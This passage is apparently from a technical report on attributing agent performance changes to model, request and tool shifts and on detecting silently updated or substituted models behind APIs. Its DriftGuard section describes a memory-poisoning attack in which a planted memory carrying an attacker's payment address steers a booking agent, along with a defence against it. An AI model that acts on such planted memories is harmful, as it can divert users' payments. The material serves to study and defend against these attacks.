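Jahani and colleagues conclude that about half of the improvement (51%) came from the model and the rest from people adapting their prompts. This split assumes that the model changes first. If the prompts change first, they contribute only 0.0020, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the model contributes 0.0144, or 88%. The Shapley shares are about 70% for the model and 30% for the prompts. All three splits correctly describe the same four numbers, but a reader who saw only the roughly even split would not learn that better prompts help only a model that can follow them.

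That study's conditions were favourable because both models were still available, the task was a single step and there were no tools. Each of the three parts is harder to estimate for an operator of a hosted agent.

The old model must still be available. An operator who runs a model with downloadable weights can keep a copy, but one who rents access to a model has to run the comparison before the provider withdraws it. The operator should also run all the combinations in the same period. Jahani and colleagues did their replay several weeks after the experiment, and reran even the original pairings so that any drift in between would affect every combination alike. If the shop reused its April results and ran only the missing combinations in July, the effects of any other change since April, such as a new harness or a different judge, would be attributed to the model or the tools.

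The old tools must still run, and they need their old data. Keeping April's code for the order lookup is not enough if the database behind it now lists the kettle as refunded. The replay also needs copies of the tools whose actions have no real consequences, or the shop will pay out every refund eight times. Reading from live systems is easier. *ATLAS* (2026) describes how engineers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, replayed 2,000 production requests before a release, with each candidate agent calling the real production tools. This is a good test of a new agent, but every run uses today's tools, so it fills in only half of the table.

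Old and new requests must partly overlap. If the shop started selling gift cards in June, April's tools cannot handle July's questions about them, and a success rate for "old tools, new requests" is meaningless. The operator can limit the comparison to kinds of request that occur in both periods and report the rest separately.

### Why recorded tool results go stale

When the old tools no longer run, the shop could give the new model the results recorded in the April trace, but this works only for calls that the old model also made. If the April agent looked up one order and the new model asks for all of the customer's orders in the past 90 days, the trace has no result for that call.

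A recorded result can also be wrong for a call that matches exactly. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads a file, edits it and reads it again. The two read calls are identical, so a store that looks up results by tool name and arguments would return the old text for the second. The paper's system reuses a result only when the agent's full history of tool calls matches a recorded one, and otherwise runs the remaining calls in a copy of the environment. It can skip calls marked as changing nothing. When many attempts at the same task ran during training, up to 70% of calls matched. However, those attempts came from one model on one prompt, and a different model, chosen because its behaviour may have changed, will probably diverge from the recorded history sooner.

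Some tools' results can safely be recorded and reused. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026), a system that checks news pictures and their captions, reuses results because each of its tools depends only on the picture and caption being checked and changes nothing. Calls to weather or stock-price tools also change nothing, but *Firefly* (2026) notes that they return different outputs for the same input over time. Firefly fills gaps in its recordings with a simulator. If a new call differs from a recorded one only in a small detail, a language model writes a plausible result. If no recorded call is close, the simulator returns an error. In Firefly's tests, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. That may be good enough for training. But if an operator used this method to compare an old model with a new one, the invented responses and errors would go mostly to the model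 whose calls differed more from the recorded ones, and the operator would mistake their effect for a drop in that model's performance.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) makes a related distinction in its evaluation. It scores decisions at fixed points using stored outcomes, but also runs whole tasks from start to finish because the fixed-point scores do not capture how repeated interventions alter the rest of the run.

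### Replaying a single run

Crossed replay explains changes in average performance over many tasks. To explain one failed run, an engineer can change a single step and let the agent continue from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) implements several such interventions, including replacing a tool's result, editing the history and swapping the model from a given step onward. The alternative is to ask a language model to read the trace and name the step that caused the failure, but the paper cites a benchmark on which the best accuracy was about 14%.

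Because a model's choices vary, Shah runs each altered version many times and compares the share of bad outcomes. One option is to alter nothing and let the agent decide again at step k. But the agent then makes every later decision again too, including the one that mattered, so an early, irrelevant step can appear to affect the outcome. Shah therefore locates the cause at the last step where deciding again makes a significant difference.

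*CausalFlow* (2026) instead has a language model propose several corrections to a step, reruns everything after it for each one, and counts the step as a cause of the failure if any correction leads to success. This is a sensible way to look for a repair, but it identifies causes too readily, because an agent that fails only some of the time may succeed on one of several reruns by luck.

Order also matters when dividing responsibility among the steps of a single run. Shah notes that if a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, each step appears fully responsible when the other is held wrong, so their effects sum to about 2. If the other step is resampled instead, each appears to have almost no effect. The Shapley estimate did better in an artificial three-step system where failure required two of the steps. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those two steps and about zero to the third, for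 a total of 0.909, very close to the true 0.91. Artificial systems are the right place to start because the true answer is known, but the demonstrations also use mocked tools without side effects. Hosted models do not reproduce their outputs exactly even at temperature 0, so Shah reports how often a replayed action matches the original.

### DriftGuard

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies counterfactual comparison to an agent's stored memories. It uses "memory drift" more narrowly than drift is defined here, to mean a false or planted memory that leads the agent off course. In its example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories before a payment. One looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address, and another looks suspicious but is harmless. Removing the bad instruction from each memory in turn and continuing the run reveals which one matters, even though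 reading the memories does not.

The procedure starts from a saved state just before an action. One branch continues with the memories as they are. In the other, a language model has rewritten one memory to remove any suspect instruction while keeping its useful facts. Both branches have the same model, tool state, copy of the environment and random seed, and both run to the end of the task. The comparison then yields four yes-or-no labels:

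- whether the agent's next action changed
- whether a successful attack disappeared
- whether a breach of policy disappeared
- whether a failed task now succeeded

Pan and colleagues repeat each pair three times and take the majority for each label. Three repeats were noticeably better than one, and five were no better than three.

Direct replay takes an extra run for every memory, which is too slow for an agent that is serving customers. The researchers therefore do the replays in advance and train a small language model to predict the four labels from what is visible before the action. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the predictor scored 0.61 on the AgentPoison benchmark, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples, scored 0.48, and random ranking scored 0.11. On the harder MPBench, the predictor scored 0.24, Claude Opus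 5 scored 0.13 and random ranking scored 0.04. In live use, the system rewrites any memory that the predictor flags. Under one kind of attack, this cut the attacker's success rate from 47% to 5% and raised the agent's task success rate from 48% to 77%. It added about 1.5 seconds per task, and direct replay was about 20 times slower.

Two features of this method carry over to dividing a decline among model, requests and tools. Both branches start from the same saved state, and each comparison changes only one thing. The main weakness, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge, also carries over, because changing one memory at a time does not capture interactions. If two memories contain the same false payment address, cleaning only one may change nothing, so neither would be identified as a cause. The predictor also learned from attacks on benchmarks, so its scores are weak evidence about ordinary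 memories that have become outdated.

### What logs alone cannot separate

Often the shop cannot rerun anything, because the provider has withdrawn the old model and the warehouse has replaced the tools. But the shop still has the traces from April and July. It can use them to calculate two of the eight success rates, 80% and 62%, and to estimate two more with a technique called reweighting.

Reweighting counts each April run more or less heavily depending on how common its kind of request became in July. If disputed refunds are twice as common in July, each April dispute counts twice. The weighted average, 76% in the example, estimates how the old model and tools would have performed on July's requests. Reweighting the July runs to resemble April gives an estimate of 68% for the new model and tools on April's requests. Zhang, Singh and colleagues obtain the weights from a classifier trained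 to tell old data from new, much like the classifiers used to detect a change.

With these four numbers, the requests account for 4 or 6 points of the fall, depending on the order in which the changes are counted, or 5 on average. The remaining 13 belong to the model and the tools together. They cannot be divided using the logs, because no run in either month combined the old model with the new tools or the new model with the old tools. The new tools alone might have cut April's success from 80% to 68% while the new model was harmless, or the other way round. Either explanation would produce the same success rates in the logs, so collecting more of the same data would not help.

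Details in the traces may still favour one explanation. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a production system that logs every tool's version, inputs and outputs. A monitoring agent noticed from the logged values that one service had silently switched from percentages (75) to decimals (0.75). The logs are strong evidence that the tool changed and of when it changed, but they don't show how many failures the change caused, because that depends on whether the old model would have handled decimals correctly.

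Reweighting also needs overlap. No weight can turn April's refund requests into questions about gift cards. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by defining a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both the old data P and the new data Q. They then split the rise in the error rate into three terms:

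E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the old and new error rates on input x, and the subscript on E gives the distribution to average over. For the refund agent, the first term covers a shift toward requests that also occurred in April but had higher error rates then. The middle term compares July with April on the same kinds of request, so it combines the effects of changes to the model and the tools. The last term covers requests that were rare or absent in April. Cai and colleagues caution that the boundary between the first and last terms can be "somewhat arbitrary". They measure the first with the old error rates and the last with the new, so the division again depends on the order of the steps.

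Later methods give more detail about the data. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) separates shifts in background variables, in the other inputs and in the outcome, and then looks for the individual variables responsible. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for the subgroups whose performance fell most, because an average can hide a severe decline among a few users. A shop could use this to find that only refunds to foreign bank cards had begun to fail. But all of these methods explain how a fixed model performs on changed data, and they have no term for a change in the model. An operator can add the model as another cause in the Shapley calculation, but needs runs of both the old and new models to estimate its share.

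They also require assumptions about what causes what. Zhang, Singh and colleagues construct two systems in which a model predicts Y from X. In the first, a shift in X also changes Y, and in the second, a shift in Y also changes X. The model's performance changes by the same amount in both, but the change should be attributed to X in the first and to Y in the second. Their method therefore starts from a known causal diagram, and it assumes that the shifts happen independently.

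Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a deployed agent that conducts job interviews by video, using 2,611 recordings that human reviewers had scored between March and August 2026. The agent's change log listed three changes to its behaviour in production. After adjusting for which reviewer had scored each recording, they found that quality rose by 0.53 standard deviations. The largest jump came in late May, seven weeks after the latest logged change.

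Zhang and Esposito consider three explanations for the movement in scores that the log does not account for. Someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository, the provider may have updated the model without changing its name, or the interviews may have changed. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May, but the recordings do not show which job each interview was for. Zhang and Esposito conclude that the data are not enough to separate the effects of the three. A delayed effect of the April release is also possible. They estimate from the size of the unexplained movement that the firm could go about five weeks without new scores before it could no longer rule out a change as large as the one its biggest release had produced. The estimate is loose (1 to 21 weeks) because it is based on 14 batches of recordings and a few sudden jumps.

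Their study also shows that a change of reviewers can hide an improvement in performance. A reviewer who joined in May was stricter than another by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches, so the unadjusted scores showed almost no trend while the agent was improving. An operator who divided that flat trend among the model, requests and tools would have wrongly attributed the new reviewer's effect to those three causes.

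### When one change causes another

The eight combinations treat model, requests and tools as three separate switches. In a working agent, moving one can move the others.

Tool results are part of the model's input, so a tool change alters what the model does next, even with the same weights. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in environments that changed partway through a series of tasks. Agents averaged 10.7 rounds of tool calls per task before a change, 12.7 on the first affected task and 11.2 by the fourth. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) finds that tool changes disrupt previously stable workflows and lead to redundant errors. An operator who tracked only the number of calls could mistake a tool change for a model change.

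A new model also uses different tools. In the same tests of long-lived agents, GPT-5.4 made 0.14 calls per task to tools that retrieve earlier records, and GPT-5.5 made 6.41, although both acted on the current environment about equally often. Suppose such a retrieval tool starts to fail on 2% of calls. A task with 0.14 calls on average would almost never notice, while a task with six or seven would meet at least one failure about 12% of the time. This is one way for a large interaction to arise between a model and a tool. (Experiments on changing tools, described later, find that the same change often harms some models much more than others.)

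Users also respond to failures. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that users took active steps in 78.7% of those where something went wrong. They corrected the model or supplied more information in about half, and rephrased the request in 22.3%. A sudden increase in long, insistent messages may therefore result from a worse model, even though it would show up as a request shift in a test on the requests.

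Some users instead lower their expectations and make easier requests. A participant in *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that collects people's own reports of how their chats went, became frustrated and "resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well". The conversation looked productive and its rating was positive. If the agent got worse and enough of the shop's customers responded this way, its success rate would go up. The division would then show a loss from the model and a gain from the requests, and the two might nearly cancel.

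How much of a change to attribute to the model depends on what the shop wants to measure, which neither the Shapley formula nor any other method of division can determine. Jahani and colleagues assigned people to models at random, so the DALL-E 3 group wrote better prompts (on average 24% longer) because it had the better model. In that sense the new model caused the whole improvement of 0.0164. Replaying old prompts on the new model shows an improvement of only 0.0084, because people can't adapt their prompts to it. An engineer studying how the model performs on given inputs would use the smaller figure, while a manager interested in the consequences of the release would use the larger one.

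### Staggered rollouts and holdback groups

An operator who controls the timing of some changes can make later attribution easier by staggering them, releasing the new model one week and the new tools another, with enough scored work in between to measure each step. The effects will still depend on the order of the changes, but the operator will know that order. Requests continue to shift in the meantime, and the gaps have to be long enough that the measurement windows don't overlap. Zhang and Esposito could not cleanly compare the agent's critical failures around a release on April 12 with those around a provider's launch on April 23, because the windows for the two dates shared two batches of interviews. Overlapping changes are hard to separate even for a provider with full access to its own systems, as later incidents at Anthropic illustrate.

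A holdback group handles shifting requests better. The operator keeps a random subset of users on the old version and moves everyone else to the new one. Both groups send requests in the same weeks, so a general shift in what customers want affects both. If the shop randomises the model and the tools separately, it gets four groups, matching the four new-request rows of the first table: 76%, 74%, 72% and 62%. On July's requests, the model accounts for 6 points of the fall and the tools for 8. The other 4 points, from April's 80% to the 76% of the group with the old model and old tools, come from the change in requests, as long as nothing else has changed for that group.

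It is better to assign each user to either the old or the new model than to assign each request separately. Someone who gets the old model in the morning and the new one in the afternoon will carry habits from one to the other, and the comparison will miss how people adapt. When users are assigned, each user's requests form a cluster, which widens the error bars.

A small holdback group takes a long time to reveal a drop in performance. With 100 scored requests a day, holding back one in ten gives 10 a day. Detecting a drop from 72% to 62% with 80% power takes about 180 held-back requests, or two and a half weeks, even without clustering. Detecting a drop from 80% to 77% takes about 1,570, or more than five months. The shop might prefer a larger group for a shorter time, although more customers would then get whichever version is worse.

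The method works only for changes that the operator can withhold from one group. The warehouse may switch off its old tools for everyone on the same day. Similarly, if a provider updates a model without announcing it or changing its name, every group gets the update. The update then creates no new difference between the groups, so the operator has to look for the change in the model's outputs.

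## Detecting a changed model from its outputs

An operator can check for an unannounced update by sending the same prompts directly to the model every week, bypassing the agent. This excludes the tools and the harness, so a lasting difference in the outputs must come from the provider's side. Updates are still difficult to detect because an unchanged model also gives varying outputs for the same prompt.

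### Why identical requests get different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the server turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens j. The server draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Lowering T concentrates the probability on the token with the highest logit, and at T = 0 the server takes that token.

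Outputs can vary even at temperature 0 because the logits fluctuate slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If results are rounded to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, while adding the two small numbers first gives 101. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the way it groups its additions changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cite a demonstration that changing batch sizes explain why repeated runs on one machine differ. Successive requests may also go to different chips. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks, the probability of each possible first token fluctuated around a steady average.

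These movements are small, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Comparing one saved reply with one new reply is therefore very weak evidence of whether the model has changed. The three methods below compare distributions instead.

### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a changed model as a two-sample problem. The operator collects one sample of completions from a reference and another from the endpoint under test (an endpoint is an address where one provider serves one named model). The reference can be a copy the operator runs if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, but for a closed model it has to be the endpoint's own earlier output.

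In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues prompted the model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, generating up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The test computes the maximum mean discrepancy between the two samples, with a kernel that counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token. This kernel is crude. If each word is a token, "Your refund is approved" and "Your refund was approved" match in three positions out of four, but putting "OK" in front of one of them leaves no matches. Gao and colleagues also tried kernels that can in principle detect any difference, but these had less power with small samples. One, for example, counts only exact duplicates, and a few dozen long completions may not contain any.

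With ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits to save money, and watermarking biases word choice so that the text can be recognised later. The test was much weaker against the mildest quantization, from 32 bits per weight to 16. It also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were encyclopedia text. Fine-tuning on one subject evidently changes a model's output on others, so an operator doesn't have to guess what a provider might have changed.

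Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that were serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights, whether the weights were run at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Only two of the companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters outputs. An audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of one Perplexity endpoint differed from those of the real Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's do. Its completions were less varied than the reference ones, so the cause could be a different sampling setting rather than a different model.

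### Log-probability tracking

A completion contains only the tokens that the server happened to draw, although the server computed a probability for every alternative. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use them to get far more information from each request. Their method has four steps:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, with its log-probabilities. Repeat this to build up a sample.
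2. Average the log-probability of each token over the sample. Providers return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token may be missing from some replies. The method then fills in the lowest value in that reply, since the missing token cannot have scored higher.
3. Do the same for a later sample, and average the absolute differences between the two sets of averages.
4. Run a permutation test on the result, shuffling replies between the two samples.

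Suppose three tokens had average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.40 and −3.10 in April, and −0.52, −1.38 and −3.60 in July. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.50, so the test statistic, which is their mean, is 0.18.

The one-letter prompt "x" can reveal an update made for an unrelated purpose because fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt. A 33-token prompt did only about one percentage point better than "x". Some changes would still go undetected. For example, a provider could shorten replies at busy times by raising the probability of the token that ends a reply, and the first token might look the same as before.

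### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for these endpoints. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

Suppose two tokens have equal logits and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At temperature 1, their shares move from 50/50 to 50.25/49.75, and by the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting this would take over 600,000 replies in each period. At temperature 0.001, the odds become e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so the favoured token appears practically every time and a handful of replies is enough to detect the change. If one token's logit had instead been 1 higher than the other's before the update, that token would have appeared every time both before and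 after, and the change would have been undetectable at the low temperature.

The paper's phase-transition theorem makes this precise. For a small change to the model, the detectability of the change from its outputs depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, which in short form is

SNR² = Var(Δz) / T²

where Δz is the change in a token's logit, and the variance is over the tokens that the model would output at temperature T. Lowering T shrinks the denominator. If a single token leads, the model outputs almost nothing else, so the variance shrinks exponentially, faster than T² does, and the ratio goes to zero. If tokens tie, the variance stays above zero and the ratio grows without limit. The exception is a change that moves all the tied tokens equally, but almost no direction of change in the weights does that.

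Rounding and fluctuations from batching make ties common in practice, though exact ties should hardly ever occur among real numbers. To find ties, B3IT sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. A prompt with an even two-way tie passes this check 75% of the time. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 78% had at least one border input. The search must be repeated for each model, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another.

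The method then records 50 replies to each border input as a reference and checks a few new replies every hour or day. In its simplest form, it raises an alarm if a token appears in only one of the two sets. If an update breaks the tie, all the new replies will be the same, and the test will almost certainly detect the change because the 50 reference replies very likely include both tokens.

False alarms are a problem because three new replies can all agree by chance even when the two-way tie is unbroken. The probability of this is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. With ten replies it falls to 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, but the cost more than triples. The money is better spent on using several prompts, provided that the operator doesn't sound the alarm whenever the replies to any one prompt all agree. With five prompts and three replies each, that rule would give a false alarm 76% of the time.

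In its experiments, the paper instead uses the total variation distance, which measures how far the new shares of each token are from the old ones, and averages it over the prompts. For two evenly tied tokens, this distance is 0.5 if the three new replies agree and about 0.17 if they split two to one. An unchanged model reaches an average of 0.5 only if all five prompts give three identical replies, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The real rate will be higher because many border inputs are lopsided. A prompt that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% produces three identical replies in 73% of checks.

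### Tests on TinyChange

Comparing detection methods requires knowing which models have changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built a benchmark for this, TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of an open-weight model. The alterations are ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA (fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights), removing weights, and adding random noise to the weights. Each comes in a range of sizes, and the smallest fine-tuning is a single training step on one conversation.

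They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. For each method, they ran 1,000 comparisons of every original with itself and 1,000 of every altered version with its original, using ten replies per prompt on each side. To imitate a busy server, they mixed the log-probability requests with random traffic. They scored the methods by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a comparison with a changed model gives a higher test statistic than one with an unchanged model. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

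| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost. It also detected smaller changes. It could reliably detect the removal of 0.1% of the weights, while the algebra questions needed about 6% to be removed and model equality testing needed half. LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect, probably because it changes the weights so little. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step.

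Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models and included even smaller changes. With five prompts and three replies each, it reached an AUC of about 0.9 at $2.2 a year, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. At the stated prices and token counts, B3IT costs about the same per request as log-probability tracking, but its yearly cost is 16 times as high because it sends 15 requests an hour instead of one. Those 15 requests make a complete test every hour, whereas log-probability tracking, at $0.14 a year, takes ten hours to collect a fresh sample of ten.

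The low score for model equality testing, 0.670, comes from one setup and is not the best the method can do. In the second paper's tests, a version at temperature 0 reached 0.88, at a cost of $67 a year. Neither set of tests included quantization, which Gao and colleagues had designed their method to detect and which is an obvious way for a provider to save money. Model equality testing also works on whole completions of any prompt, including the operator's own, which single-token methods can't do.

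### Suspected changes at commercial providers

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025. The time they tracked each endpoint adds up to 42.8 endpoint-years. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. Fireworks had the highest rate of any provider, at 2.2 per endpoint-year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, but they also made up most of the sample.

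Monitoring detected no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in 6.9 endpoint-years. The overall rate would imply about six, so OpenAI's models probably changed less often than average. But detecting none in that period is still compatible with one change per endpoint every two or three years, and some changes may have been too small to reach the high alarm threshold.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found changes on 8 of them. Over those 3.3 endpoint-years, the rate was about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, nearly three times the earlier rate. For several reasons, this does not mean that providers had begun to change their models three times as often.

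With only eight changes, chance alone could put the rate anywhere from about 1.0 to 4.7 a year. The eight may also not be independent, because two were on the same DeepSeek model at different companies, and the researchers suspect a similar swap at both.

The samples also differ. The first study could include only endpoints that return log-probabilities, and the second could include only the 53 of 93 candidates on which the search had found a border input.

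The thresholds differ even more. The first study raised an alarm only when the test statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A statistic of 1.0 means that token probabilities had moved by a typical factor of 2.7, so the study probably missed many of the small changes that the method catches in the laboratory. The second study counted a change only when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Border inputs can react to much smaller changes, which would raise the count. But a change in the first or last four days could not be counted, so the effective period was closer to 15 days than 23. Correcting for that alone would raise the rate to about 3.7.

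Neither study could check most of its alarms. Of the four providers asked about suspected changes in the first study, two didn't reply, and the other two, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One alarm in the second study has a clear explanation. Together AI's public changelog shows that on January 29, 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. An operator who relied on the model's name instead of reading the changelog would not have known about the switch.

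*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that uses longer outputs. It samples outputs from a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, uses a permutation test to compare them, and combines the evidence over time to mark when stable periods start and end. In controlled tests, it detected changes of model version, quantization and serving software. When one model was monitored at several providers, some endpoints were much more stable than others.

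### Tool calls across providers of one model

An agent depends on a model for tool calls that the harness can run, as well as for the right first token. The probes described so far contain no tools, so they can't test these calls. The best evidence on tool calls comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models. After complaints about tool calls at other providers, it began sending the same 4,000 requests to each provider and comparing the results with those from its own service.

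Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports two measures. The first is whether the provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's does. The score is F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the requests on which both call a tool, FP those on which only the provider's model does, and FN those on which only Moonshot's does. The second measure is the share of calls whose arguments fit the tool's declared format. These are some of the results for the model Kimi K2 0905 on November 15, 2025:

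| Provider or software | F1 | Tool calls | Calls in valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | (reference) | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | at least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76% |
| SGLang | at least 80% | 1,269 | 73% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |

The F1 scores need a baseline, because sampling makes an unchanged model's outputs vary between runs. When Moonshot reran its own service, F1 averaged only 84%, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80%. Kaplan recommends this kind of null test. Without it, a score of 80% would look like a serious fault.

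The format errors matter a great deal for agents. If 28% of calls are invalid and the errors are independent, a task that needs five calls has about a 19% chance of finishing without an error. A good harness returns the error to the model and lets it try again, which saves some of these tasks but adds cost and time.

Four providers in the table, including Together, scored between 72% and 73%, close to the score of SGLang itself. SGLang and vLLM are free programs for running models, and many providers build on such software, so the similar scores look more like a shared software problem than four separate decisions to serve a cheaper model. Moonshot recommends that providers use guided encoding, which prevents the model from producing tokens that would break the format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces some failures to the chat template, the file that turns a conversation and its tool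 definitions into a prompt, and advises using copies of the model with a corrected template. Such a correction can greatly change an agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights, and a probe consisting of the letter "x" might not detect it.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many user-reported anomalies to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode, and the company has since added tests of image input, long answers and complete coding tasks. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each, so it suits checking a new provider or release but is far too demanding for hourly monitoring.

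Differences between providers become drift when an operator switches providers without knowing it. OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, can send successive requests for one model to different companies. An operator can prevent this by naming the provider in each request, as Moonshot does in its own tests. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 in the last quarter of 2025. Providers of the same model differed in speed, maximum prompt length and how they reported errors. Any of these differences can break an agent even if the weights are identical. For example, a provider with a lower limit on prompt length may reject the long histories that build up over many tool calls.

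### Substituted models

Some sellers may serve a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini that operate where the official service is expensive or unavailable. They identified 17 of these resellers, whose addresses appear in the code of 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that poor results alone don't identify the cause, and that even a fingerprint match with another model is evidence of substitution, not proof. The results are weak evidence about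 mainstream providers, but an operator who buys access from an unofficial reseller has good reason to test it.

Recent methods try to distinguish substitution from legitimate differences in settings. *KBF* (2026) fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge. In tests on 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. But with only 16 comparisons, even a method with a 17% false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms about one time in 20.

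Partial substitution is harder to find. A seller might send one request in ten to a cheaper model, and a fault on some of an honest provider's servers would look similar, as it did in Anthropic's serving faults of 2025. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of requests an auditor needs:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the probability that a probe detects a substituted reply, and δ is the acceptable risk of detecting none. In a test with a small Qwen model quantized from 16 bits to 4, the best probe had a q of 0.42. If one request in ten goes to the substitute and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing it, the auditor needs about 72 requests. If the share is one in a hundred, the auditor needs about 710. A worse probe had a q of 0.06, about the same as the false-alarm rate, so it could not reveal the substitution.

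*API-TAIL* (2026) examines individual replies. An unusual temperature or system prompt makes all of a provider's replies a little more or less typical of the model, while partial substitution leaves most replies normal and adds a few that the claimed model would hardly ever produce. In the paper's tests, this distinction kept false alarms under control across honest providers. However, *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of audit methods that found output-based checks unreliable against quantized or partial substitution, and the newer methods have not yet been tested against a seller who is trying to defeat them.

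### What operators can monitor, and what an alarm means

Each method excludes some endpoints. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues requested log-probabilities from the 710 endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, and 164 (23%) returned them. An endpoint can also stop supporting a method. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own service, so one-token probes became impossible on OpenRouter. B3IT requires control of the temperature, so it would not work with Kimi's thinking mode, which fixes the temperature at 1.0. It also requires the first output token, which two endpoints in the B3IT survey did not show because they hid the model's reasoning.

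A provider could also recognise the probes, because thousands of requests for one token after the letter "x" are easy to spot. It could then answer them with stored copies of the old replies. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues think this unlikely, because being caught doing so would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. A more ordinary risk is that a provider caches replies to short requests to save money and accidentally hides a change. Mixing in prompts that resemble real traffic reduces both risks but costs more.

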